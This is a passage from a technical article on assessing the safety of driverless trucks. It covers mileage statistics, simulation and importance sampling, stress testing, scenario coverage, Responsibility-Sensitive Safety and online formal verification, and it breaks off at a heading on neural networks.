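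Truck developers also estimate the total risk from its parts. Kodiak describes a probabilistic risk assessment that identifies which problems contribute most to the risk and compares the result with human drivers. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but the estimate of total risk leaves out any problem that nobody has put into the model.

Researchers can also estimate collision rates from near misses. They measure how close vehicles come to colliding, fit a curve to the closest cases and extend it to actual collisions. Betschinske and colleagues report that this has matched real accident statistics with much less driving, although the results are sensitive to how closeness is measured. The method works best for failures that develop gradually. If a truck always stops in good time behind cars, researchers can't use that record to predict how it will respond to an object it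 doesn't detect.

Developers can also replace some of the driving with simulation, where they can make rare events happen often. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten approaches can fully replace driving on real roads.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula 3/n is valid only if each mile or scene counted is an independent, representative sample of future driving.

Scenes in real samples overlap, so an engineer learns much less from a hundred scenes of one traffic jam than from a hundred scenes from different days. Similarly, ten trucks that pass the same tyre tread provide only one observation of it. If scenes come in groups of 20 and each group is worth only one observation, 300,000 scenes count as 15,000, and they rule out a missing category with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

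Road conditions also vary by place and season. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Similarly, a million truck miles between Dallas and Houston provide little evidence about crosswinds on the way to Phoenix, and summer miles provide little evidence about January, even on the same route. A developer can partly correct for this by counting miles separately for each route and season, but then each count is smaller and each limit is higher.

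Software changes may be the biggest problem. If the 500,000 miles were spread evenly over Aurora's four major releases and only the latest counted, the limit would rise from 6 to 24 events per million miles. Discarding the earlier miles entirely is too strict, since most of the truck's behaviour carries over and developers can replay old recordings through the new software. But Betschinske and colleagues point out that even small changes can significantly alter a system's behaviour. Driving the miles needed to rule out fatal crashes at today's rate would take years, and developers are unlikely to leave their software unchanged for that long.

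### A great many rare surprises

A truck may keep failing in new ways even if its developers fix every failure they find. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, uses two imaginary vehicles to show why.

Each vehicle meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Each drives a billion miles in testing, so it meets about 1,000 surprises, and engineers fix every kind they see.

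| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | Practically all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

If there are many rare kinds of failure, a billion miles of driving and about a thousand fixes leave the vehicle almost exactly as dangerous as before. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because the rare kinds together make up much of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a blog post, concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a vehicle safe enough, and that the vehicle would need some way to detect that it is facing a surprise.

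Before the fixes, the two vehicles have the same failure rate, so a count of miles can't distinguish them, but the Good–Turing estimate can. After a billion miles, the vehicle with 100 kinds of surprise has had nearly all of them several times, so almost no kind has occurred only once. The vehicle with 100,000 kinds has had about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of kinds that have occurred only once, and the estimate correctly predicts that the next surprise will almost certainly be of a new kind.

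A developer could get a hint much sooner. Among the first 20 surprises, the vehicle with 100 kinds of surprise should produce about two pairs of the same kind, while the other would almost never produce one. At one surprise per million miles, a fleet of 200 trucks would reach 20 within a year. Developers could publish how many of their serious incidents repeat an earlier kind, which would be more informative than another mileage total.

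Koopman's numbers are illustrations, and the slides mark the words "heavy tail distribution" with a question mark. His conclusion also depends on how many kinds of surprise each fix removes. If engineers respond to a ladder on the road by training the software to recognise ladders, they remove one kind. If they make the truck slow down for any solid object it can't identify, they may remove thousands, including many they never saw, but they may also cause more false braking.

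A fix can fail to correct even the problem it targets. In a later article, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a March 2026 report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's robotaxis learn to stop for school buses. He speculates that software trained as a single network from sensors to steering is harder to correct. He also argues that many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person touching a pole with a stop sign on it may be a pedestrian waiting to cross or a road worker about to turn the sign round.

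Koopman thinks the useful question is whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks robotaxis are at least a decade away from that and may never get there. His evidence comes mostly from city streets. Trucks on a few highways should meet fewer combinations of people, signs and local customs, so their tail of rare failures may be lighter, but nobody has published the counts of repeated and unique failures needed to check this.

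### What crash records can show so far

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use. The reports are valuable for learning how individual crashes happened, but they are a poor basis for a crash rate because they don't include the miles driven or establish who was at fault.

For driverless trucks, the mileage is the bigger limitation. At the human rate, a fleet would average 0.83 police-reported crashes over 500,000 miles and would have about a 44% chance of having none. A record of no crashes or one crash over that distance would therefore be weak evidence of whether driverless trucks are safer or more dangerous than human-driven ones.

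Supervised testing provides more miles, but they are harder to interpret. TuSimple counted one crash, in Tucson, in 7.2 million miles. That gives an upper limit of about 0.66 crashes per million miles, well below the 1.66 police-reported crashes per million miles for human-driven trucks. But TuSimple counted only crashes it considered its own fault, while the figure for human-driven trucks includes every truck involved in a crash. TuSimple's trucks also had safety drivers, who may have prevented crashes that a driverless truck would have had.

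## Testing scenarios in simulation and on tracks

Rare failures take too long to appear on the road, so developers stage dangerous situations. They do most of this in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, and some of it on closed tracks.

### From a range of values to a test run

An engineer turns a logical scenario, such as a cut-in, into a test by picking one value from each of its ranges. A script then places the truck and the car on a digital map with those speeds and positions. The simulator advances time in small steps, perhaps 20 per second. At each step it sends the driving software information about the surroundings, receives steering and braking commands, and calculates how the truck moves. Afterwards, a program checks for collisions and near misses. A common measure is the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed.

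Some simulators send the driving software a list of exact object positions, which skips the perception step. This takes little computing power, but it can't reveal that the software mistakes a tyre tread for asphalt. To test for that error, the simulator has to supply camera images and lidar readings, either recorded or artificial.

Testing every combination of values quickly becomes impossible. A cut-in might depend on the truck's speed, the closing speed, the gap, the car's sideways speed, the weight and height of the load, the slope, the road's grip, the wind and the light. Testing ten values for each of these ten parameters would take ten billion runs. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) reports that a 30-second scenario took 20 to 25 seconds to run in CARLA, an open-source simulator. At that speed, a thousand computers would need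 about seven years to test the cut-in alone.

Engineers can instead draw the values at random, as often as they occur in real traffic. The share of runs that end in a crash then estimates the probability p of a crash. With n runs, the relative error of this estimate is about

1/√(np)

In n simulated runs, each with probability p of a crash, the expected number of crashes is np. Estimating p with an error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, or 100 million runs if p is one in a million. A thousand computers could finish these runs in about 26 days, but doing this for 40 kinds of traffic situation would take almost three years, and the software would change in the meantime.

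### Making rare events common

Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more frequent in the test and then corrects for the change. Engineers draw each scenario x from a new distribution q and calculate

probability of a crash ≈ (1/n) × Σ c(x) × P(x)/q(x)

where c(x) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the probability of the scenario in real traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

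Suppose, using invented numbers, that one cut-in in 10,000 is very tight and that the truck crashes in one in 100 of those. The probability of a crash is then one in a million per cut-in. If the simulator makes half of all cut-ins very tight, one run in 200 ends in a crash, and 20,000 runs produce the 100 crashes needed. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million.

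This method gives a failure probability, but the result can be wrong even when it looks precise. Suppose an unrelated bug also makes the truck crash in one in a million ordinary cut-ins, so the true probability is two in a million. The 10,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly miss the bug, and the engineers would report half the true figure with an apparent error of 10%.

The calculation also requires knowing P(x), and Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, point out that the necessary traffic data are expensive and often incomplete. They propose measuring what share of all possible scenarios is dangerous, regardless of how often each occurs. They argue that this share ranks highly automated vehicles in about the same order as crash rates would. But it doesn't give a crash rate, because if 1% of scenarios are dangerous, those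 scenarios might happen every day or never.

### Searching for the worst case

Engineers can use optimisation to find crashes without estimating their probability. They choose a score, such as the smallest gap during a run between the truck and a car cutting in. A program might run 50 random cut-ins, keep the ten with the smallest gaps, change them slightly and repeat until the truck hits something.

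Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches simulations for the most likely crash. Searches that ignore likelihood often find absurd crashes, such as one with a car that swerves across three lanes while braking as hard as it can. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program chooses a disturbance at every step, such as sensor noise or sudden braking by the car ahead. It gets a reward for causing a crash and a penalty of −log(probability) for each disturbance. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the crash with the smallest total penalty is the most likely one.

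Both methods produce only examples. Adaptive stress testing can estimate the probability of the particular crash it finds, but not of all crashes together. If a search finds no failures, there may be none, or the search may have covered the wrong scenarios. Searching works best when the score worsens gradually as the truck gets closer to failing. A truck might stop well short of a 10-centimetre strip of tread but fail to detect an 8-centimetre one, so the first run would not show that a failure is close.

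### Traffic trained to cause trouble

Simulated drivers can also learn to create difficult situations. In 2023, a team at the University of Michigan introduced dense reinforcement learning for this purpose. Most driving is uneventful, so a program trained on all of it takes a long time to learn which manoeuvres are dangerous. According to Mcity, the university's test facility, the team removed the long stretches when everyone behaves as expected and kept the moments that require action, such as when a driver runs a red light.

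Researchers tested a real automated vehicle among simulated traffic on highway and city tracks, using a method that sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. At the top of that range, 1,000 runs would replace 100 million. The simulated drivers behaved dangerously more often than real ones, and the researchers corrected for this difference so that the method gives a failure probability. Without that correction, the tests would give only examples of failures, not their probability. The speed-up applies only to failures that other drivers provoke, so it doesn't help test for failures such as not detecting debris.

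### Scenes from language models and world models

Researchers also use language models to write test scenarios. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, gave GPT-4o mini the text and sketches from American crash reports. The model described each crash in a restricted vocabulary, and a template turned the description into a simulation with 2,000 variations. The researchers compared the model's descriptions with ones written by people in 50 cases and found the model 99% accurate.

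Accurate extraction can't supply details that a report lacks. If a report gives no speed, the program assumes 10 metres per second (22 miles per hour), which is far too slow for a highway. The researchers chose the ranges that the variations come from, so the share of variations that end in a crash is not the probability of a crash. The simulated vehicles consistently broke the traffic rules as intended, but sometimes the scenario made them do so. In one case, the simulation forced the vehicle into a junction to reproduce a brake failure.

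Chandra Shekar and Arab had a language model write simulation code from the results of a hazard analysis. It produced 1,000 scenarios in 2.3 hours, compared with 45 hours by hand. About 8% of a sample of 200 did not match their descriptions, so somebody still has to check the scenarios against them.

World models are neural networks that learn from recordings of driving and generate new scenes, often as video that responds to what the vehicle does. A world model could show a strip of rubber on dark asphalt under a thousand lighting conditions. But if few such strips appear in the recordings, the generated rubber may be easier to see than real rubber. The generated scenes also can't be used to estimate how often a truck will fail unless someone establishes how often each scene occurs on the road.

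### A driving test for Autoware

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Autoware, an open-source driving system. The test covers a car driving in a city in good weather, with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour.

The first part is the driver licensing test, which has 14 kinds of scenario. For the cut-in, the researchers took 11,701 real examples and calculated how hard the automated car would have to brake in each situation. They left out situations that were trivial or impossible and tested the rest most densely where hard braking was necessary. They ran each case three times, and a single collision meant that the system failed the whole scenario. These are some of the results:

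| Scenario | Cases | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 40 | 0 |
| Vehicle cuts in | 46 | 14 |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 51 | 51 |
| Person crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 |
| Person crosses elsewhere | 33 | 26 |
| Vehicle stopped at an angle on the road | 84 | 0 |

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It avoided a collision in 499 of the 723 cases, or 69%. The researchers deliberately included many hard cases, so this isn't an estimate of how often it would avoid a collision on the road. In one easy case, a pedestrian was 14.7 metres away, and the car braked too late and too gently.

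In the second part, the driving intelligence test, Autoware drove around 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity's track. At each step, the simulator gave every nearby manoeuvre a score:

chance that a driver makes the manoeuvre × chance that it causes a crash

It then made the most threatening vehicle up to 3,000 times as likely to do something dangerous and used importance sampling to correct the result for this increase. Autoware crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, around 1,000 times the human rate.

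The test also found a bug that nobody had specified in advance. Autoware sometimes got stuck in a roundabout, but only when another vehicle was in a particular position. Its developers then fixed the bug. This is good evidence that random traffic can reveal failures that a fixed list would miss. But the crash rate leaves out runs in which the car got stuck, and a truck stuck in a highway lane would be a serious hazard.

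There are two other reasons to treat the crash rate as incomplete. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of objects, so its perception software could not fail. The simulator also estimated the danger of each manoeuvre with a model of a human driver instead of Autoware, so it focused on situations that would be hard for a person and did little extra testing of those that would confuse only software.

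### Reconstructed crashes and an attentive driver

Aurora sorts the situations its trucks may meet into common, rare and unseen. According to *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations*, Aurora tests the rare and unseen ones more often than they would occur on the road. Many of these tests are "imminent collision" tests, in which another road user puts the truck in danger. Aurora builds them from NHTSA's list of crash types and varies the speeds, distances and lane positions.

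*Preventing fatal collisions* (Beuse, 2023) describes an analysis of fatal crashes involving heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash. Aurora reconstructed these crashes in simulation and concluded that its system would have prevented all 29.

The result is encouraging, but 29 crashes is a small number. Even if they were a random sample of such crashes, a system that failed to prevent one in ten would still have about a 5% chance of preventing all 29. Human drivers also caused these crashes, often perhaps because they were tired or distracted, and software doesn't get tired. The exercise cannot include crashes that only software would cause, such as the one in which TuSimple's truck carried out an old steering command.

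The reconstructions are also approximate. For a similar exercise with 14 fatal crashes in California, Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024) notes that the simulations used and varied details from police reports and may differ from the original crashes. It concluded more cautiously there that the system "would not have caused" any of the crashes, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them.

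Waymo, the robotaxi company, compares its software with a simulated human driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes this driver as sober and always watching the conflict, a standard that no real driver meets all the time. In reconstructed fatal crashes, the simulated driver avoided 84% of the serious injury risk when it drove the vehicle that had to respond. Waymo's software has to do at least as well in each group of related scenarios, so that good results with cars can't hide bad results with pedestrians. The comparison covers both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury.

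Waymo also checks that its scenarios can distinguish a quick reference driver from a slower one. If both would avoid every crash, or neither could avoid any, the test can't be used to compare drivers. A similar comparison would make Aurora's 29 crashes more informative, because an attentive human might have prevented many of them too.

Waymo's test has limits that matter more for trucks. It covers responses to other people's surprising actions, but not to broken sensors. It also leaves out later crashes caused by an emergency manoeuvre. A truck could therefore pass by braking hard for a car ahead, even if the car behind then ran into its trailer. Kusano and colleagues state that the test isn't meant to estimate a crash rate, since Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur.

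### A perfect coverage score

Developers also need to show how much of a scenario they have tested. Chandra Shekar and Arab divide the range of each parameter into bins and calculate a coverage index:

coverage = average of (bins tested / bins defined) over all parameters

The tests of encounters with pedestrians and cyclists used 7 vehicle speeds, 5 walking or cycling speeds, 8 angles, 9 distances and 6 times of appearance. The runs included every value at least once, so the coverage index was 1.0, which the paper calls "100% parameter space coverage". But the index measures coverage of each parameter separately, so nine well-chosen runs would have given the same score.

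| What the tests must include | Minimum number of runs |
|---|---|
| Every value of each parameter | 9 |
| Every pair of values | 72 |
| Every set of three values | 504 |
| Every full combination | 15,120 |

The researchers did 1,024 runs, half of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They therefore tested at most about 3% of the full set of combinations. They also report testing 87% of the combinations they considered critical. That figure is more useful, but it depends on whether they identified the critical combinations correctly.

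The simulated vehicle collided in 12% of the runs. A coverage score measures which tests the engineers ran, not whether the vehicle passed them. Lighting and weather varied between runs but were not part of the score, so the score would still have been 1.0 if every test had taken place at noon.

Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, write that developers usually measure coverage for one factor at a time, or for two or three together. They propose drawing each traffic scene as a network, with a point for every vehicle and lines showing which vehicle is following, beside or facing another. A computer can then check which arrangements the tests include, however many vehicles are present. The network describes a truck boxed in by five cars much better than separate counts of speeds and gaps do, but it leaves out hazards such as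 a tyre tread on the road unless somebody adds debris to it.

### How far the simulator is from the road

Sensors are one source of error in simulation. Waymo's main solution is to record real sensor data on a track and replay them to new software, sometimes after changing the position or speed of another vehicle. Aurora's perception tests also come mostly from real recordings, in which people have labelled objects such as debris. These data are realistic but limited to things that somebody has already recorded.

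Simulations of driverless trucks need other drivers who react to the truck. In a plain replay, the recorded cars cannot react to anything new, so if the truck brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the car behind may drive straight into it. Liu and colleagues used traffic models that react, and gave each simulated driver some chance of not paying attention. These simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The close match is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the researchers had used the same crash records to set how often drivers fail to pay attention. A better check would be to predict crashes in a city whose records they had not used.

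Errors in tyre and brake models can also let a truck pass a simulated test when it would crash on the road. Suppose a loaded truck can brake at 5 m/s² in the simulator but only 4 m/s² in reality. From 65 miles per hour, the simulated truck stops in 84 metres. After the same distance, the real truck is still doing 29 miles per hour. Trailers make accurate modelling harder, because the simulator also has to predict when the trailer will swing or push the tractor round.

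Engineers measure these errors by running the same scenario on a track and in the simulator. They can compare when the truck starts braking, where it stops, how far the trailer swings and what the outcome is. Waymo, for instance, checks that its simulator reproduces the outcomes of track tests.

Comparing simulated runs with track runs can't directly confirm very small probabilities. If 300 paired runs all agree, the simulator could still be wrong about the outcome in up to 1% of similar cases. The accuracy of a simulated failure rate of one in a million therefore depends on the simulator being right in situations far rarer than any the engineers checked.

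Track tests also provide data on things that trucks rarely encounter. Aurora's trucks have never observed a person lying in the lane of a public road, so its engineers record people lying on a track, along, across and diagonally to the lane. But *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety*, by the truck developer Waabi, points out that track tests are hard to repeat exactly, involve few kinds of vehicles and objects, and exclude many dangerous situations. Waabi and Mcity both combine a real vehicle on a track with simulated traffic. The tyres, brakes and trailer are real, and a collision with a simulated car does no damage, but the simulated cars still have to look and behave like real ones.

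### What 4.5 million passed tests show

Before Aurora's driverless launch, its system met more than 10,000 requirements and passed 4.5 million tests, according to Amazon's *AUMOVIO and AWS join forces to transform autonomous driving development*. The tests may be more demanding than ordinary driving, but they don't give a failure rate, because Aurora chose many of them for being rare and difficult. If they had instead been independent, random examples of what trucks meet on the road, and the simulator were accurate, the chance of failure per encounter would probably be below 1 in 1.5 million.

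Passed simulation tests are good evidence that the software handles those particular situations in the simulator, and rerunning the tests helps catch old mistakes that return in a new version. Aurora's *Virtual testing the invisible accelerator* goes further and treats a version that passes more tests than its predecessors as better. This can be misleading, because a version that newly passes a thousand easy tests but newly fails ten in which a mistake could kill someone has a higher total, even though it should not be released.

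Aurora also uses permutations of NHTSA's crash types to train and validate its system. If the same scenarios serve both purposes, the software may have learned to handle those scenarios without learning the general skill. Developers can reduce this risk by withholding some scenarios from the engineers who train the software. Liu and colleagues propose that outside organisations run the tests, without access to the software's inner workings, and randomise the traffic on every lap so that developers can't prepare for it.

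## What formal verification can prove

In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical model of the truck and the traffic around it, state what must never happen, and prove that it can't happen in the model. A proof about following distance covers every speed and gap in the model, including combinations that nobody thought to list, just as a proof that two odd numbers always add up to an even number covers every pair. A simulator, by contrast, can run thousands of versions of a vehicle cutting in front of the truck and still miss a failure that lies between two of the tested values.

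A formal proof covers only what is in its model. If the model contains only vehicles, the proof does not cover a strip of tyre tread in the lane.

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known set of driving rules that comes with a proof. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is meant to produce a vehicle that never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. It isn't meant to prevent every crash, because a car with other cars on all sides can do nothing if one of them drives into it, and could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot.

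RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit the vehicle ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. The first rule requires a minimum gap of

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. The formula assumes the worst behaviour that the model allows. The front vehicle suddenly brakes at its maximum, b_f. The rear vehicle accelerates at a_acc until it responds, then brakes at b_r or harder.

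Take a truck following a car, both at 29 m/s (65 miles per hour). Suppose that the truck responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 1 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², while the car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². (All these values are illustrative.) The required gap is

14.5 + 0.1 + 108.8 − 52.6 ≈ 71 metres

or about 2.4 seconds of travel. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| What changes | Gap required |
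|---|---|
| Nothing | 71 m |
| The car can brake at 9.8 m/s² | 80 m |
| The truck can brake at only 3 m/s² | 107 m |
| The truck takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 108 m |
| The car stops dead against an obstacle | 123 m |

The proof that the rule works is short. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is below the required minimum. The truck then has ρ seconds to respond, after which it must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Any crash must be preceded by a dangerous situation. When that situation begins, the gap is exactly the minimum, which the formula makes large enough to avoid a crash. The truck therefore gets through the first dangerous situation and starts the next from a safe gap, so the same argument applies each time, however long it drives.

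If several vehicles are nearby, the truck can apply the rules to each one separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the rules never require a vehicle to speed up for someone approaching from behind, a requirement that could conflict with braking for someone ahead. But the rule for following other vehicles therefore doesn't require the truck to respond to a car that is about to run into the back of the trailer.

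### When the car ahead stops dead

A truck that keeps its 71-metre gap can still hit the car in front if an assumption about braking fails. A car that runs into the back of a stationary queue can stop far more sharply than its brakes allow. If the car stops instantly, the truck hits it at about 46 miles per hour. If the car brakes normally but the truck's brakes manage only 3 m/s², the truck hits it at about 33 miles per hour.

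Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than assumed. A developer could assume that the car might stop instantly, but the truck in the example would then have to stay 123 metres, or more than four seconds, behind it, and other cars would keep moving into the gap. The researchers therefore want regulators to set the assumed values, which could differ for wet or icy roads and for automated and human drivers.

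A cut-in can also break a guarantee that no crash will happen. If a car cuts in 20 metres ahead of the truck, the situation is immediately dangerous, although the truck did nothing wrong. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model requires the truck to brake, but braking may not prevent a crash. The proof would then support only the weaker claim that the truck didn't cause the crash.

### A standard for assumptions

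IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out the minimum that a safety model must assume about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. It does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee overall safety (IEEE, 2022). An amendment in May 2026 added more scenarios and kinds of road user (IEEE, 2026). Aurora, Waymo and Nvidia are among the eight companies with a vote in the working group.

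Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* that the standard prescribes neither how the automated vehicle should behave nor how to test whether it conforms.

Developers also need numerical limits on how other road users behave, such as how hard they brake. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived limits for four scenarios from recorded traffic, but left motorways for future work. A guarantee that relies on such limits is partly statistical, because some drivers will exceed them. In a hypothetical case where one hard braking in 100,000 is sharper than the assumed maximum, the proof does not cover that one.

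Even if every vehicle conforms, they may not be safe together. Li and colleagues illustrate this with points on a sheet of paper, where two points count as "safe" if they are within some distance of each other, say 10 centimetres. Two points on opposite sides of a reference point can each be 10 centimetres from it but 20 centimetres from each other. On a highway, trucks from two developers might drive on either side of an empty lane. Each developer has shown that its truck can move safely into that lane if the vehicle on the far side stays where it is. If both trucks move over at the same moment, they may collide.

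Li and colleagues propose that a regulator publish a set of reference vehicles. Each developer would separately test its own design against them. Surprisingly, a larger set can make it possible to guarantee the safety of more designs, because fewer designs are then compatible with every reference vehicle and each of these has fewer others to be safe with.

### Checking each plan on the road

Engineers can also verify each plan while the truck is driving, just before the truck carries it out. This is called online verification.

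*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, describes a traffic situation with 63 quantities: four for each of ten nearby road users, three for each of five lanes, and eight for the automated vehicle. If each quantity can take 20 values, there are 20⁶³, or about 10⁸², different situations. Nobody could check them all in advance, but verification done while the vehicle is driving only has to check the situation the vehicle is in.

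Their method places a safety layer between the planner and the controller. In every planning cycle, it does the following:

1. It computes every position that each nearby road user could lawfully reach at each future moment. This calculation is called reachability analysis.
2. It takes the first part of the planner's intended path and adds a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking or moving onto the shoulder.
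3. It computes all the space the vehicle might occupy along this combined path, allowing for sensor noise and imperfect steering.
4. It accepts the path only if that space never overlaps with the space the others might occupy at the same moment.

If a new path fails the check, the vehicle carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the last path that passed. The vehicle starts from a standstill, which counts as safe, and from then on it always has a verified manoeuvre to fall back on. Stopping safely on a busy highway is a separate problem.

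Pek and Althoff explain in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* why the manoeuvre has to end in a state in which the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. A vehicle may be clear of other road users at the end of its planned path but still be unable to avoid a crash a second later. Ending the manoeuvre stopped in a suitable place or at a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead avoids this.

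The regions that other vehicles might reach grow quickly. If a car can speed up or brake at 8 m/s², the range of places where its front bumper might be is 8 metres long after one second, 32 after two and 72 after three. To limit this growth, the software assumes that drivers don't reverse in a lane, move into a lane for oncoming traffic, or keep accelerating beyond a set speed. If a driver does one of these things, the software drops that assumption for them. It also verifies only a short stretch of the intended path, because a longer one would nearly always overlap with one of these regions.

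A truck needs to plan further ahead than a car. Stopping from 65 miles per hour takes about 8 seconds at 4 m/s² and 15 seconds at 2 m/s², while Pek and Althoff planned five seconds for the car's fail-safe manoeuvre. Li and colleagues add that the approximations behind fast reachability methods get worse with time, which limits the methods to short horizons. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff propose handling a shortage of computing time by doing a rough, very cautious check first, then refining it if time allows.

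*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* offers a guarantee of "legal safety", which means that the vehicle won't cause a crash as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on other people's common sense, but their own guarantee doesn't cover a crash in which the car ahead runs into a stationary queue, because its driver has broken the rules. The truck following at 71 metres would have the same problem with either method.

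With the safety layer, nobody has to prove anything about the planner. *SanDRA* (2025), for instance, lets a language model choose the driving manoeuvres, checks them with reachability analysis, and keeps a fail-safe path ready. A developer can retrain such a planner without redoing the proof, whereas a safety record based on miles driven becomes much weaker evidence when the software changes.

### A hostile planner in a BMW

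Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series at speeds of up to 34 miles per hour, and the car stayed safe in every one. In one experiment, they installed a planner that chose speeds at random and made the car weave from side to side. The planner did not react to a foam car in the lane, but the safety layer stopped the BMW just short of it. In others, the BMW swerved around a simulated car that cut in and braked, and around a foam pedestrian.

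This is good evidence that the method works on a real car in staged situations, but a truck could not safely make the same swerves. The BMW's sideways acceleration reached 4.1 m/s² in the swerve around the car and 4.8 m/s² in the one around the pedestrian. The rigid truck in the earlier rollover calculation tips at about 4.9 m/s², and real trucks tip at lower values. If the model doesn't include rollover, a path can be proven collision-free and still roll the truck over.

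They also measured how often the safety layer would step in during ordinary driving. A person drove the BMW through dense traffic near Munich, and the researchers ran the checks afterwards on the recordings. On the drive with the most interventions, 98.36% of 6,157 checks passed. The other 101 had these causes:

| Cause of the intervention | Checks |
|---|---|
| Justified: driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
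| Justified: too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 |
| Justified: pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 |
| Unjustified: right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 |
| Unjustified: numerical software found no path | 14 |
| Unjustified: another car drove off the edge of the map | 7 |

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. The car's passengers might hardly notice, but the same percentage drop would slow a truck from 65 miles per hour to about 45, perhaps with a car close behind. The method ignores vehicles behind in the same lane when calculating braking, because the law makes them responsible for keeping their distance. The lack of right-of-way rules should matter less on a highway than in a city, though merging traffic creates similar disputes.

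A newer benchmark, *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* by Tran, Riviere and colleagues, tests whether a safety layer helps an existing system. It simulates encounters in which an oncoming vehicle makes a U-turn or swerves around an obstacle, and counts a collision as avoidable if the Japanese framework's careful driver would have prevented it by braking. Autoware, the open-source driving system, and six learned driving programs all had some avoidable collisions. Adding a safety layer that checks Autoware's control commands improved its results substantially.

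Steering might still have avoided a collision labelled "unavoidable". Oncoming vehicles matter less on divided highways, so a similar benchmark with stationary queues and loaded trailers would be more useful for trucks.

### Proofs that a computer checks

People make mistakes in long proofs, so researchers use software called theorem provers to check every step. Sarah Loos, André Platzer and a colleague used one in 2011 to verify adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead.

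Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, did the same for RSS with a theorem prover called KeYmaera X. Their model combines continuous motion with the separate decisions that a computer makes. The main step is to find a statement that stays true after every decision. For a truck at position x_r behind a car at x_f, it is

x_r + v_r²/(2·b_r) ≤ x_f + v_f²/(2·b_f)

If both vehicles brake, the truck stops behind the place where the car stops. A theorem prover confirmed that the RSS rules keep this true, so the two never collide.

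Strauss and Mitsch also proved that if the gap is even slightly less than the formula requires, some behaviour allowed by the model leads to a crash. The 71 metres therefore include no margin for measurement errors. If the truck's speed sensor reads 29 m/s when the true speed is 30, the truck needs about 79 metres.

The rules allow the controller to choose any acceleration within a permitted range. Strauss and Mitsch therefore proved that a particular controller stays within that range, and that translating such controllers into Python preserves the guarantee. The second proof ignores rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. These proofs link the mathematics to the software much more strongly than most proofs do, but they cover only a small program.

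The proofs apply to driving in a straight line, either behind another vehicle or towards one. Sideways motion and tyre friction are left for future research, and including friction would make the equations harder to solve. These omissions are serious for a truck, because jackknifing and rollover depend on both.

### Neural networks

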